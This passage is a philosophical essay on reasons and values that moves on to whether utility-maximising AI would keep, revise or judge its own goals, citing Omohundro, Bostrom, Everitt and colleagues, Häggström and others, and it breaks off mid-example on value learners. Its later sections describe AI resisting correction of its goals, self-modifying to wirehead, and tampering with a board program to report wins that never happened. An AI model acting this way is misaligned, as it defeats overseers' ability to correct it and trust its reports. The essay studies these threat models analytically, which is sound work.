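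In W, the number for two properties together need not equal the sum of their separate numbers. Keeping her job is worth 80 and telling the truth 60, but the two together are worth 100. Dietrich and List treat it as a special case when every property has a fixed weight and the agent adds the weights. We can say that cowardice counts against every cowardly act to the same degree only in that case.

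Without the assumption about bundles, the weighing relation can even run in a circle. A car buyer might rank speed above size, size above low emissions, and low emissions above speed. If each of the three cars on sale has exactly two of these properties, her ranking of the cars is consistent whichever properties motivate her. But if she compares the cars two at a time and considers only the properties on which they differ, her choices also run in a circle. Such circles would be a problem for anyone who wants the weighing relation to record which properties are better.

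The theory can also represent the addict's reasons. Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons, which ought to affect an agent's preferences whether or not they do. If we apply the addict's weighing relation only to the property that motivates him, relief from craving, the drug comes first. If we also include the theft and the lost years, which he accepts as normative reasons, the drug comes last. The theory therefore explains both the ranking he acts on and the one by which he judges his life, using the same weighing relation with different lists of properties.

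### Which properties are on the list?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, calls the theory a "rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", an established method of scoring options by their attributes. The new part is that the list of attributes can change from one situation to the next, and Schwarz complains that Dietrich and List don't explain what determines which attributes are on it. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup motivates you predicts the same choice. We could exclude that model by requiring every attribute on the list to be one of your reasons, but then we would have to know your reasons before using the model, so we couldn't use it to explain what a reason is.

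This is a good objection, and it makes Axiom 2 harder to test. Dietrich and List discuss a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. When he starts to care about Bordeaux, he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves it. They answer that a further property, the sophistication of the food, must have started to motivate him too. Perhaps it did, but if a theorist may add an unnoticed property whenever a preference changes unexpectedly, the axiom rules out no change in preference, and neither does a theory that allows unlimited redescription of outcomes.

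Dietrich and List's later paper, *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), lets the motivating properties include facts about the context as well as the option. Staying at home can then be cowardly when Maurice has been offered the mountains, but not when his only alternative is Rome. This explains his circular preferences in a way he would recognise. An observer could still explain them by some silly property that happens to fit. To choose between the explanations, she would have to ask Maurice or see how he responds to another frightening invitation.

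Schwarz adds that the model covers only some of the things people call reasons. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but few people care about rain as such. They want to stay dry, and an umbrella helps with that when it rains. Similarly, the witness may say she should testify because the judge is likely to believe her. That makes her testimony more likely to help the truth come out, but it doesn't belong in a list of what ultimately matters to her.

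### Evaluative concepts as features

Anyone who puts "cowardly" on the list must also specify which acts are cowardly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons, which involve evaluative concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty. Philosophers call such concepts "thick" because they both describe and evaluate a thing. Preference is a thin concept because it only ranks one option above another. A utility function is equally thin, and someone who knows only the function can't predict how the agent would want to treat an unfamiliar case.

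As a first pass, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating a utility function as the source of an agent's preferences instead of a summary of them. Each evaluative concept becomes a feature of the options, and the function combines the features. A simple version for the witness would be:

utility = a × honesty + b × comfort − c × cowardice

Here a, b and c are the weights she gives to the three features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much to recommend this but think it falls short because it puts all values on one scale, does not justify the weights and makes evaluative concepts look simpler than they are. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knows, and judging whether an act is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Cowardice is at least as complicated, because it depends on what the witness feared, how great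 the danger was and what else she could have done.

They therefore propose modelling human decisions in three stages. In the first, a separate procedure for each concept evaluates the options. In the second, the agent combines these evaluations as far as the context allows, perhaps recording why it made a particular trade-off, and may leave some pairs of options unranked. In the third, it chooses an action based on the resulting preferences. The employer's bonus then affects the second stage but leaves the witness's first-stage verdict on cowardly silence unchanged, so the bonus no longer hides that verdict.

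Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend formal systems for reasoning about norms, including the argumentation frameworks that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. The modeller lists arguments and notes which attack which, and a program works out which to accept. The witness's argument is that her silence would be cowardly. Her brother attacks it by saying that silence would be prudent because she has two children to feed, and she attacks his argument by replying that she could find another job within months. Nothing attacks her reply, so the program accepts it, rejects her brother's argument and accepts her original one. If her brother then showed that no firm in town hires people who have testified against an employer, the program would reject both her reply and her original argument.

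This is closer to strong evaluation than a utility function is, because the program tracks what the verdict depends on and withdraws the verdict when that support fails. But the program takes the list of attacks as given, so someone still has to judge whether another job within months is a good enough answer to a worry about feeding two children.

### Values as things to pay attention to

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call a family of structured ways to represent values and norms "thick models of value". Such a model restricts what can count as a value without settling which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues think bare preferences lack this structure. If a man puts his career before his relationships, his ranking looks the same whether he is ambitious or has given in to social pressure.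 Written principles have a similar weakness. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the system should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas.

Edelman and colleagues describe several kinds of restriction. A modeller can limit what values may be about, require them to connect with practices in which people justify their actions, look for considerations that prove good from many standpoints, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, for example, London and Heidari (2023) model well-being by what people are able to do and be, and reject the assumption that every part of a life can be measured on one scale. Edelman and colleagues call the whole approach "still mostly theoretical".

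Its most developed example is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), earlier work by some of the same people. The paper adopts Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something the person wants to honour.

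They make this definition more exact by defining an attentional policy as a criterion that a person pays attention to when she makes a choice. The policy is "constitutive" if she considers paying attention to that criterion part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. On this definition, "honesty" names several values. One person attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand her, and a third to whether she can wholeheartedly stand behind her own words. For the witness, courage might include watching for moments when she is about to decide out of fear and for chances to tell people what they need to know, but not her bad nights.

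### When one value is wiser than another

Klingefjord and colleagues also say that a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by the wiser value, she no longer needs to choose by the other one there. This can happen because the wiser value makes clear what was really important about the other, which Taylor calls an "epistemic gain". It can also happen because the wiser value balances the other against further concerns. Here Klingefjord and colleagues draw on Chang, who writes about "more comprehensive" values. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, respect for the person you are talking to may explain when honesty should come first and when tact should.

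Suppose the witness has always valued loyalty, which for her meant asking what her colleagues wanted from her. During the trial she starts to ask instead whether they could rely on her word in future. She finds that the new question covers everything she cared about in the old one, and she stops asking what they want. By the definition, she now considers reliability wiser than her old form of loyalty, at least when she is deciding whether to testify. A "moral graph" collects judgements like this one. Each link joins two values in a particular context and points to the one that people consider wiser.

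Klingefjord and colleagues tested this on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. A chatbot interviewed participants about what they attend to in such choices and turned their answers into short descriptions of values. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a particular context. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had selected experts beforehand.

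The trial is good evidence that people who disagree about abortion can accept a common procedure. It is much weaker evidence that the values at the top are wiser, since people can think a procedure is fair even when it gives the wrong answer. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on such a graph for future work, so the trial couldn't show whether an AI system would act on these values.

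The interviews may also have changed what some participants meant. According to Edelman and colleagues, people who at first wanted a chatbot to advise against abortion because of the Bible later mentioned things like the chance to consult trusted mentors. They may have cared about this all along, but someone who believes scripture settles the question could fairly complain that the interview had replaced her conviction with a milder one.

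The graph also differs from what the witness did because it ranks values, whereas she condemned a desire. If her wish for comfort counted as merely instrumental, the interviewer would leave it out, and if it counted as a value, it would appear in the graph as something she wants to honour. Either way, the graph would not record that she found the wish base.

### Where the standard comes from

Somebody has to supply each of these models with a standard of worth. Dietrich and List accept this about their own theory. In one of their examples, a politician supports invading an oil-producing country because it promises cheap oil. They think cheap oil explains his preference without justifying it, but that judgment follows from views about just war, not from the axioms. An agent can also respond to the right properties but weigh them wrongly. The employer's lawyer may see that silence would be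 cowardly and still rank "keeps her job and is cowardly" above "tells the truth". His preferences can satisfy both axioms, just as the witness's do.

Dietrich and List also leave open whether a weighing relation consists of judgements about which bundles are better or only of dispositions to prefer some bundles to others. Ruth, who thinks cowardice is base, and Clara, who has a brute aversion to it, could therefore have the same weighing relation.

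Even the witness's reversal may not have been a judgement of worth. Suppose her employer makes a moving speech the day before the trial, and the thought that testifying would be disloyal starts to motivate her. Her preference may reverse again in the same way. To call the first change insight and the second manipulation, we have to know which properties are normative reasons. Dietrich and List allow that an agent can ask herself this question, but their theory doesn't supply the answer.

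The definition of "wiser" has a similar gap. A recruit to a sect may sincerely report that obedience has shown her what was really important about kindness, and that she no longer needs to think about kindness. If "really important" means what she now considers important, her change counts as an improvement in the graph. If it means what is in fact important, someone has to know what that is before anyone can use the definition.

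A defender can reply that no theory of reasons does more. Logic doesn't provide the premises of an argument, and a theory that set the correct weight of cowardice would be a moral theory, open to dispute like any other. Klingefjord and colleagues take from Taylor the idea that people can justify a step from one value to another without appealing to an ultimate principle. The witness can explain what her old idea of loyalty left out, while someone who moved in the opposite direction might be unable to say what reliability leaves out.

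This reply is right, and given it, demanding a model that proves its own standard seems unreasonable. A better test is whether an agent could use the model to state its reasons and to revise its verdict when a reason fails. The three-stage model and the argumentation framework pass that test, unlike a bare utility function. But an agent that relies on a designer for its weights and the attacks between arguments can revise only its verdicts, while the witness can also ask whether she has been giving cowardice the right weight.

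### Putting a value into words

Taylor gives another reason to doubt that a fixed weighing relation could capture what she does. He argues in *Responsibility for Self* that when people put a half-formed sense of what matters into words, they partly change it, and that the value isn't complete until they describe it. They still can't make it whatever they like, since some descriptions distort it and people deceive themselves.

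Suppose the witness has called her silence cowardly for weeks when a friend remarks that she seems to be waiting for someone's permission. The phrase strikes her as right. She recognises the same habit in her lifelong dealings with her father, and she becomes less ashamed of her silence and more impatient with it. Dietrich and List could represent this by adding "waits for permission" to the properties that motivate her. But their weighing relation is the same in every state of mind, so they would have to say that she was always disposed to give this property its present weight and had only failed to notice it. On Taylor's view, finding the words gave the property some of that weight.

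Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change a weighing relation. If it can, a model of the witness needs a rule for how her weights change, and the rule must distinguish a better understanding of her silence from a more flattering one. Making that distinction would again require a standard of worth, which somebody would have to supply.

Participants in the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues said it gave them a better idea of what was important to them. This fits Taylor's view, but it also fits the simpler view that the interviews uncovered values they already had. And because a chatbot worded the descriptions, it may have helped shape the values. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate what a user would have reported unprompted from what the system suggested and the user accepted. Their warning is about values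 written as plain text, but it applies to these interviews too. Researchers could check by having two chatbots with different styles of questioning interview the same people. If the descriptions largely agreed, that would be some evidence that people held the values before the interviews put them into words.

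## What does a utility maximiser find when it assesses its own objective?

In the models of reasons, somebody always had to supply a standard of worth. An agent that maximises a utility function already has one in that function, and can apply it to anything that affects outcomes, including its own goals. If the agent could rewrite its utility function, it would predict what would happen under each candidate, score the results with its current function and adopt the candidate with the highest score. With few exceptions, that would be the function it already has.

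### Why every goal passes its own test

Suppose one program wants to own as many stamps as possible and another wants to write as many poems as possible. Each can rewrite its own goal. The two are equally capable and make the same predictions:

| Goal from now on | Stamps owned | Poems written |
|---|---|---|
| Stamps | 100 | 3 |
| Poems | 5 | 80 |

The stamp counter uses its current goal to decide, so it compares 100 stamps with 5 and keeps that goal. The 80 poems make no difference because its utility function gives them no value. The poem counter compares 80 poems with 3 and keeps its goal too.

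The same reasoning works for any utility function u and any alternative v. An agent that pursues u picks a plan with the highest expected u of all the plans open to it. An agent that pursues v picks from the same plans, so it can't end up with a higher expected u:

expected u if the agent pursues u ≥ expected u if the agent pursues v

The two sides are equal if the plan the agent would pick for v is also a best plan for u, for example because v is u on another scale. Otherwise, the agent expects to lose by switching.

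The proof assumes that the agent's goal affects the outcome only through the plan the agent carries out. This means that nobody rewards or punishes the agent for having the goal, both functions take the same resources to store and compute, and u assigns no value to the agent's goals themselves. The agent must also be good at finding the best plan, since an incompetent stamp counter might end up with more stamps if it tried to make money instead.

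The proof holds whatever u counts. An agent that wants to frighten as many children as possible expects to frighten fewer if it takes up poetry, so its goal also passes the test. An agent's approval of its own utility function is therefore no evidence that the goal is worth pursuing, just as a teacher would learn nothing from full marks if pupils marked their exams using their own answers as the key.

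We can't fix the test by comparing how well each agent does by its own standard, because utility scales are arbitrary. The stamp counter scores 100 and the poem counter 80, but we could just as well double the poem counter's numbers and give it 160.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect their utility functions. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants to play chess, and predicts that the robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

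In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. The stamp counter would stop learning Portuguese if it found that the dealers in Lisbon speak English. Bostrom thinks keeping its final goals can matter more to a software agent than surviving, because a copy with the same goals would pursue them in its place.

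Refusing to give up a goal does not by itself show that an agent judges the goal worthy. Ruth refused the pill that would have stopped her minding cowardice, but the stamp counter would also refuse a pill that stopped it caring about stamps, because it would then own fewer of them. The stamp counter would find it harder to imitate the addict who hates his craving. He would gladly take a pill that removed it, because he judges the craving by something other than how much of the drug he will get.

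### Three ways to score a changed future

The proof also assumes that the agent scores the future by its present utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared this with two other ways of scoring it. At each step, their agent chooses both an ordinary action and the utility function, or the policy, it will have at the next step. They deliberately exaggerate its powers by letting it make any such change at any time. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ makes later steps count for less.

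A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts that it will keep acting as it does now no matter how it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts that if it changes its goal, it will act on the new one.

In their example, a program plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command, instead of a move, that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. A hedonistic program submits the command and afterwards only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. A realistic program doesn't submit it, because it foresees that it would then play arbitrary moves and win fewer games.

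To illustrate the difference with numbers, suppose the stamp counter's stamps are worth 0.6 a year under its present function, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it adopts the function that always gives 1, it still collects stamps this year because it has already chosen this year's action. We assume it collects none afterwards.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
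| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

Keeping the goal is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 6. The hedonistic agent expects to score every year as 1 after the switch, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep collecting after the switch, so it predicts 6 either way. The realistic agent expects one good year and then nothing if it switches.

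Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. It is always optimal for the hedonistic agent to adopt the utility function that gives 1 to everything, because 1 is the highest possible score at any step. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function, in all the situations it actually reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

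Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain won't modify itself at all. The later theorem by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties in any way. They admit it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they measure performance by the agent's original utility function and assume that this function is what the designer wanted.

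Being able to give up a goal does not make the hedonistic agent a better judge of its goals, because it ends with the same one wherever it starts. It would abandon healing the sick as readily as frightening children, since the function that always gives 1 is easier to satisfy than either. Its approval shows that a goal is easy to satisfy, while the realistic agent's approval shows only that the agent already has the goal. A witness who reasoned hedonistically would need neither courage nor comfort, because she would make herself pleased with whatever happened at the trial.

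The realistic agent has practical drawbacks too. If its designers specified the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. It may also modify itself to stop exploring its surroundings if exploring lowers the utility it expects. And the theorem protects only the utility function, so the realistic chess program might still tamper with the board program to make it report wins that never happened. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses a similar case, in which an AI manipulates an internal meter that measures its progress. The paper concludes that the AI's goal was always a high reading on the meter and that people were mistaken about it.

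### When changing a goal pays

Miller and colleagues hold that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects to gain from the change, as measured by its current function. Such gains are possible when one of the assumptions in the proof fails.

In the simplest case, someone pays the agent to change its goal. Suppose a collector offers to lock 150 stamps in a vault in the stamp counter's name if it becomes a poem counter. It would own 155 stamps if it switched and 100 if it didn't, so it accepts. After switching, it compares 80 poems with 3 and approves of its new goal. It has approved of two different goals on successive days without learning anything about the merits of stamps or poems.

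Threats can also lead a maximiser to change its goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI, which orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because it works out that this leads to more paperclips.

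An agent can also gain by making its promises credible. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that promises Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, the AI has no reason to give her the reward, and Alice foresees this. Suppose the stamp counter asks Alice, a dealer, for 40 extra stamps today and promises to restore her damaged album next year, which would use up 10 of its stamps. She refuses because she expects it to break its promise. The stamp counter then adds a penalty of 50 for broken promises to its utility function and lets her read the code. Alice agrees, and the stamp counter expects 130 stamps instead of 100.

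For this to work, other agents must be able to see at least part of the utility function, and the agent must need something from them. If the agent deals with the same people repeatedly, a good reputation may serve the same purpose. But once it has made the change, it will restore the album even if nobody would find out that it hadn't. The agent has acquired something like honesty, but chose it for the sake of stamps rather than for its own worth. That doesn't prove the new goal is unworthy, since a child who learns honesty to avoid punishment may grow up to be an honest adult.

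An agent can also have reason to change its utility function to save memory. Suppose the stamp counter's function contains a long rule for valuing triangular stamps. The rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever mattering and would then be worth 100 stamps, so its expected value is 0.1 stamps. If storing it uses memory worth 2 stamps, the agent should delete it.

Bostrom mentions a case that comes closer to a judgement of worth, in which an agent wants to become the kind of agent that acts from a certain value, such as compassion. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that utility never depends on what the agent has changed in itself. If the stamp counter's function gives 120 for being compassionate, and compassion would leave it with 5 stamps, the change is worth 125 and the agent makes it. An agent whose function gave 120 for being cruel would make itself cruel by the same calculation.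 As with a meta-ranking that we merge into a single function, the agent uses the value of 120 to assess its lower goals but never assesses that value itself.

Miller and colleagues expect these exceptions to matter more as competition grows. An AI with no serious rivals could keep its goal unchanged. One facing a few powerful agents would adjust its goal to gain their trust or deter them. If there were thousands of equally strong rivals, each AI could survive only by giving up nearly all of its original goal, and they might all end up with almost the same utility function. This agreement wouldn't be evidence of worth either, since the agents would have converged on whatever helps them survive.

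### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Some philosophers deny that an agent makes any mistake if it drops its goal for no gain. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but doesn't require it to keep those goals. If an agent abandons a goal on Monday and fails to achieve it on Tuesday, it no longer has the goal when it fails, so it never neglected a goal it had at the time.

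In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the wish overnight and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational if she doesn't press it, because she still wants the wall blue then and can't achieve that without pressing the button. Southan answers that she can evaluate the future by her current goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it happens after she has lost that goal.

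They disagree about what the goal covers. If Marian wants the wall to be blue at the end of the week, even if she no longer cares by then, the critic is right. If she wants to paint it only as long as she feels like it, she loses nothing when the wish goes away. The stamp counter has the first kind of goal, since its function counts all its future stamps, including those it won't care about. The inequality therefore holds for agents like the stamp counter, but Southan, Ward and Semler are right that it doesn't hold for everything we might call a goal.

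However, their argument wouldn't give an agent a way to judge the worth of its goal. They claim that an agent may change its goal without being irrational, but this doesn't mean it has a reason to change. For example, Marian could lose interest in the blue wall overnight without discovering anything wrong with blue.

### Does intelligence bring better goals?

A realistic agent would keep a bad goal, and Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent could have one. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might want only to count the grains of sand on the beach at Boracay.

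Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also more modest than it sounds, because by "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man could still be excellent at planning.

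Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs do motivate people, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some writers defend this claim but then rely on a stronger one, and so exaggerate the danger of hostile AI. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which almost any goal and level of intelligence can be combined in every environment, from a weak version, on which they can be combined in some environment. Their cases of bargaining and competition count only against the strong version. The weak version is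 enough for the question of worth, because if a highly intelligent agent can have an unworthy goal in even one environment, intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent will reject such a goal.

### Four replies to one question

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument that AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the claim that it could have any goal refers to instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but think it is invalid to combine them.

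They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life, and change. They ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same, and reject four possible answers because people reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström replied to each.

| Possible answer | Häggström's reply |
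|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | False, since a superintelligence can think about anything people can think about |
| It can, but doesn't | It sometimes would, though how often is uncertain and may depend on its design |
| It reflects, but never revises its goals | Nearly true, with exceptions such as threats and bargains |
| It revises its goals, but doesn't act on the new ones | Impossible, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

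His argument for the third reply uses the inequality. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal needs a criterion for "better". It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, by some measure of worth, and then to pursue that.

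This answer is consistent, but if Häggström may redescribe the goal whenever an agent gives it up, then no agent can ever reject its final goal as unworthy, and his claim becomes true by definition. We met the same difficulty with utility functions that fit any behaviour after the event. We can then no longer use the claim to predict whether an actual intelligent machine would be a paperclip maximiser or the more open-minded agent. Häggström concedes that his reply has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

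Häggström's fourth reply also rules out less than it seems to. He defines goals as whatever an agent acts to achieve, so an agent can't have a new goal and ignore it. But this definition still allows an agent to judge its goal unworthy without adopting a new one. The witness who keeps quiet does this when she judges her goal of comfort to be base but doesn't make courage her goal. An AI could be in her position.

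### Thoughts a Go program could have

Müller and Cannon also imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Writers on AI risk suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also think that superior play is a more honourable way to win than bribery, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They say that the line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't "seems to be arbitrary".

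Häggström answers that a thought can be accessible to a program in two senses. The program may only be able to consider whether a statement is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it wouldn't conclude that it is. For a program whose only goal is to win at Go, Häggström says, "better" means winning more games. It is then false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal, and the program is intelligent enough to reject the statement.

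That is a poor account of what the words mean. When Müller and Cannon call superior play more honourable than bribery, they aren't talking about how many games the program will win, and a superintelligence that understood English would know this. Häggström has a better answer for statements whose meaning doesn't depend on the program's goals. The program could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and reply that it cares about Go instead. It would understand the criticism completely and still have no motive to act on it.

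Häggström suggests that our willingness to change our goals may be a sign of confusion, since people often don't know what they ultimately want. His human example of the maximiser's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his mother to buy his next dose. The comparison fits Frankfurt's wanton, who has no view on his craving. Our addict also stole from his mother, but he despises the drug for that reason. If Häggström is right, our addict may just be less clear about what he wants. Taylor would say that our addict understands something about his craving that the wanton doesn't. We can't use the inequality to decide between these views, because it assumes an agent whose final goal is already fixed.

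### Moral knowledge without a moral motive

Häggström admits that most of his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if anyone who learned them were bound to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true. If it were, a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would give up paperclips.

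In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that even this wouldn't make a bad superintelligence impossible. He separates moral reasoning from moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with every superintelligence being excellent at ethics, perhaps writing the best papers in moral philosophy and giving the best advice. The thesis is only that a superintelligence might not want to do what its papers recommend. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that people develop moral and other abilities together. Dung replies that Railton's point concerns what an agent can work out, and that an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips has no reason to change that goal to fit its moral conclusions.

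People seem to change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence might not. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. But being unable to revise a goal doesn't stop us from judging its worth. A hunger striker can't revise his drive to eat, yet he judges that something else matters more and acts on that judgement. If drives are our final goals, then people sometimes judge and act by another standard, and Dung needs to explain why a superintelligence couldn't. His other suggestion, that people and AI systems may work differently, is safer.

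Dung then considers moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. In its strong form, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, at least to some degree. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. They were almost evenly split on internalism, with about 41% for it and 45% against. Together, the two views seem to imply that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would want to act on it.

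Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might be able to say what people ought to do but feel no motivation to do it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say her statements aren't sincere moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" to mean only what other people call right. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist will conclude that it never really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

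He is right that the definition can't protect anyone, but it does affect how we should describe the agents in this debate. The witness who keeps quiet can satisfy strong internalism, because her judgement may give her some motivation to testify, though not enough. A maximiser whose utility function gives no value to morality has no such motivation. A strong internalist would therefore deny that it judges its goal to be wrong, while an opponent of internalism can say that it makes this judgement but is not motivated by it. They predict the same behaviour and disagree only about whether to call what the machine does a judgement.

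Dung also points out that engineers can train a system to maximise almost any reward function, including a misguided one. Programs that play video games, for example, sometimes learn to collect points by moving in circles for ever. Dung takes this as some evidence that a system's final goal is independent of its ability, where a goal is just a pattern in behaviour. The evidence is weaker on a richer notion of a goal, since a system trained on a reward needn't pursue it. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward function to train a system that handles a wide range of complex tasks. If they couldn't, general ability would place some limits on goals.

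### What each side means by "reflect"

Much of this dispute depends on what "reflect" means. Müller and Cannon illustrate general intelligence by contrasting an army general with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general keeps reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But she is still choosing means to victory. The stamp counter reflects in this way when it gives up Portuguese. Müller and Cannon need a different kind of reflection, in which the general asks whether the war is just.

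Müller and Cannon could answer that an agent clever enough to rethink how it pursues its goal is clever enough to question the goal itself, and that nobody has given a reason why it should stop short of doing so. This is convincing as a claim about ability, and neither Häggström nor Dung disputes it. But both deny that the agent's conclusion would change what it does. For Häggström, a machine reflecting on whether to change its final goal is working out which goal it should adopt to best serve its present one. Dung accepts that the agent could reason about ethics as well as any philosopher, but on his account it has no motive to act on the result. For Müller and Cannon, reflecting on a goal includes being open to changing it because of the reasons one finds, as people sometimes are.

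Häggström and Dung are right about an agent whose fixed utility function determines everything it does. It can examine its goal by any standard it understands, but it will act on the verdict only if doing so scores higher on that function. Müller and Cannon are right that this describes reflective people poorly, and they have good reason to ask why a machine with all our abilities should fit the description. But the human example shows only that some intelligent agents revise their goals for good reasons, not that all would, and Bostrom's thesis requires only one that wouldn't.

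The stamp counter could therefore write an essay arguing that a life spent on stamps is wasted. It could answer every objection, and readers might find no mistake in it. It would write the essay if doing so earned it stamps, and then it would go back to collecting.

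## Can an agent treat its objective as a fallible guess about worth?

The stamp counter never doubted that stamps were what mattered. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, the value learner, which starts without knowing its utility function. It has a list of candidate functions and gives each one a credence, the probability that it is the right one. It then picks the plan with the highest weighted sum:

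score of a plan = credence in u₁ × expected u₁ + credence in u₂ × expected u₂ + …

Unlike the stamp counter, such an agent can discover that it has probably been pursuing the wrong goal.

### A goal that loses credence

Suppose a value learner considers two hypotheses, that stamps are worth pursuing and that poems are. The function for the first gives a point for each stamp, and the function for the second gives a point for each poem. The learner starts with a credence of 0.6 in the stamp hypothesis. As before, a year of collecting yields 100 stamps and 3 poems, and a year of writing yields 5 stamps and 80 poems.

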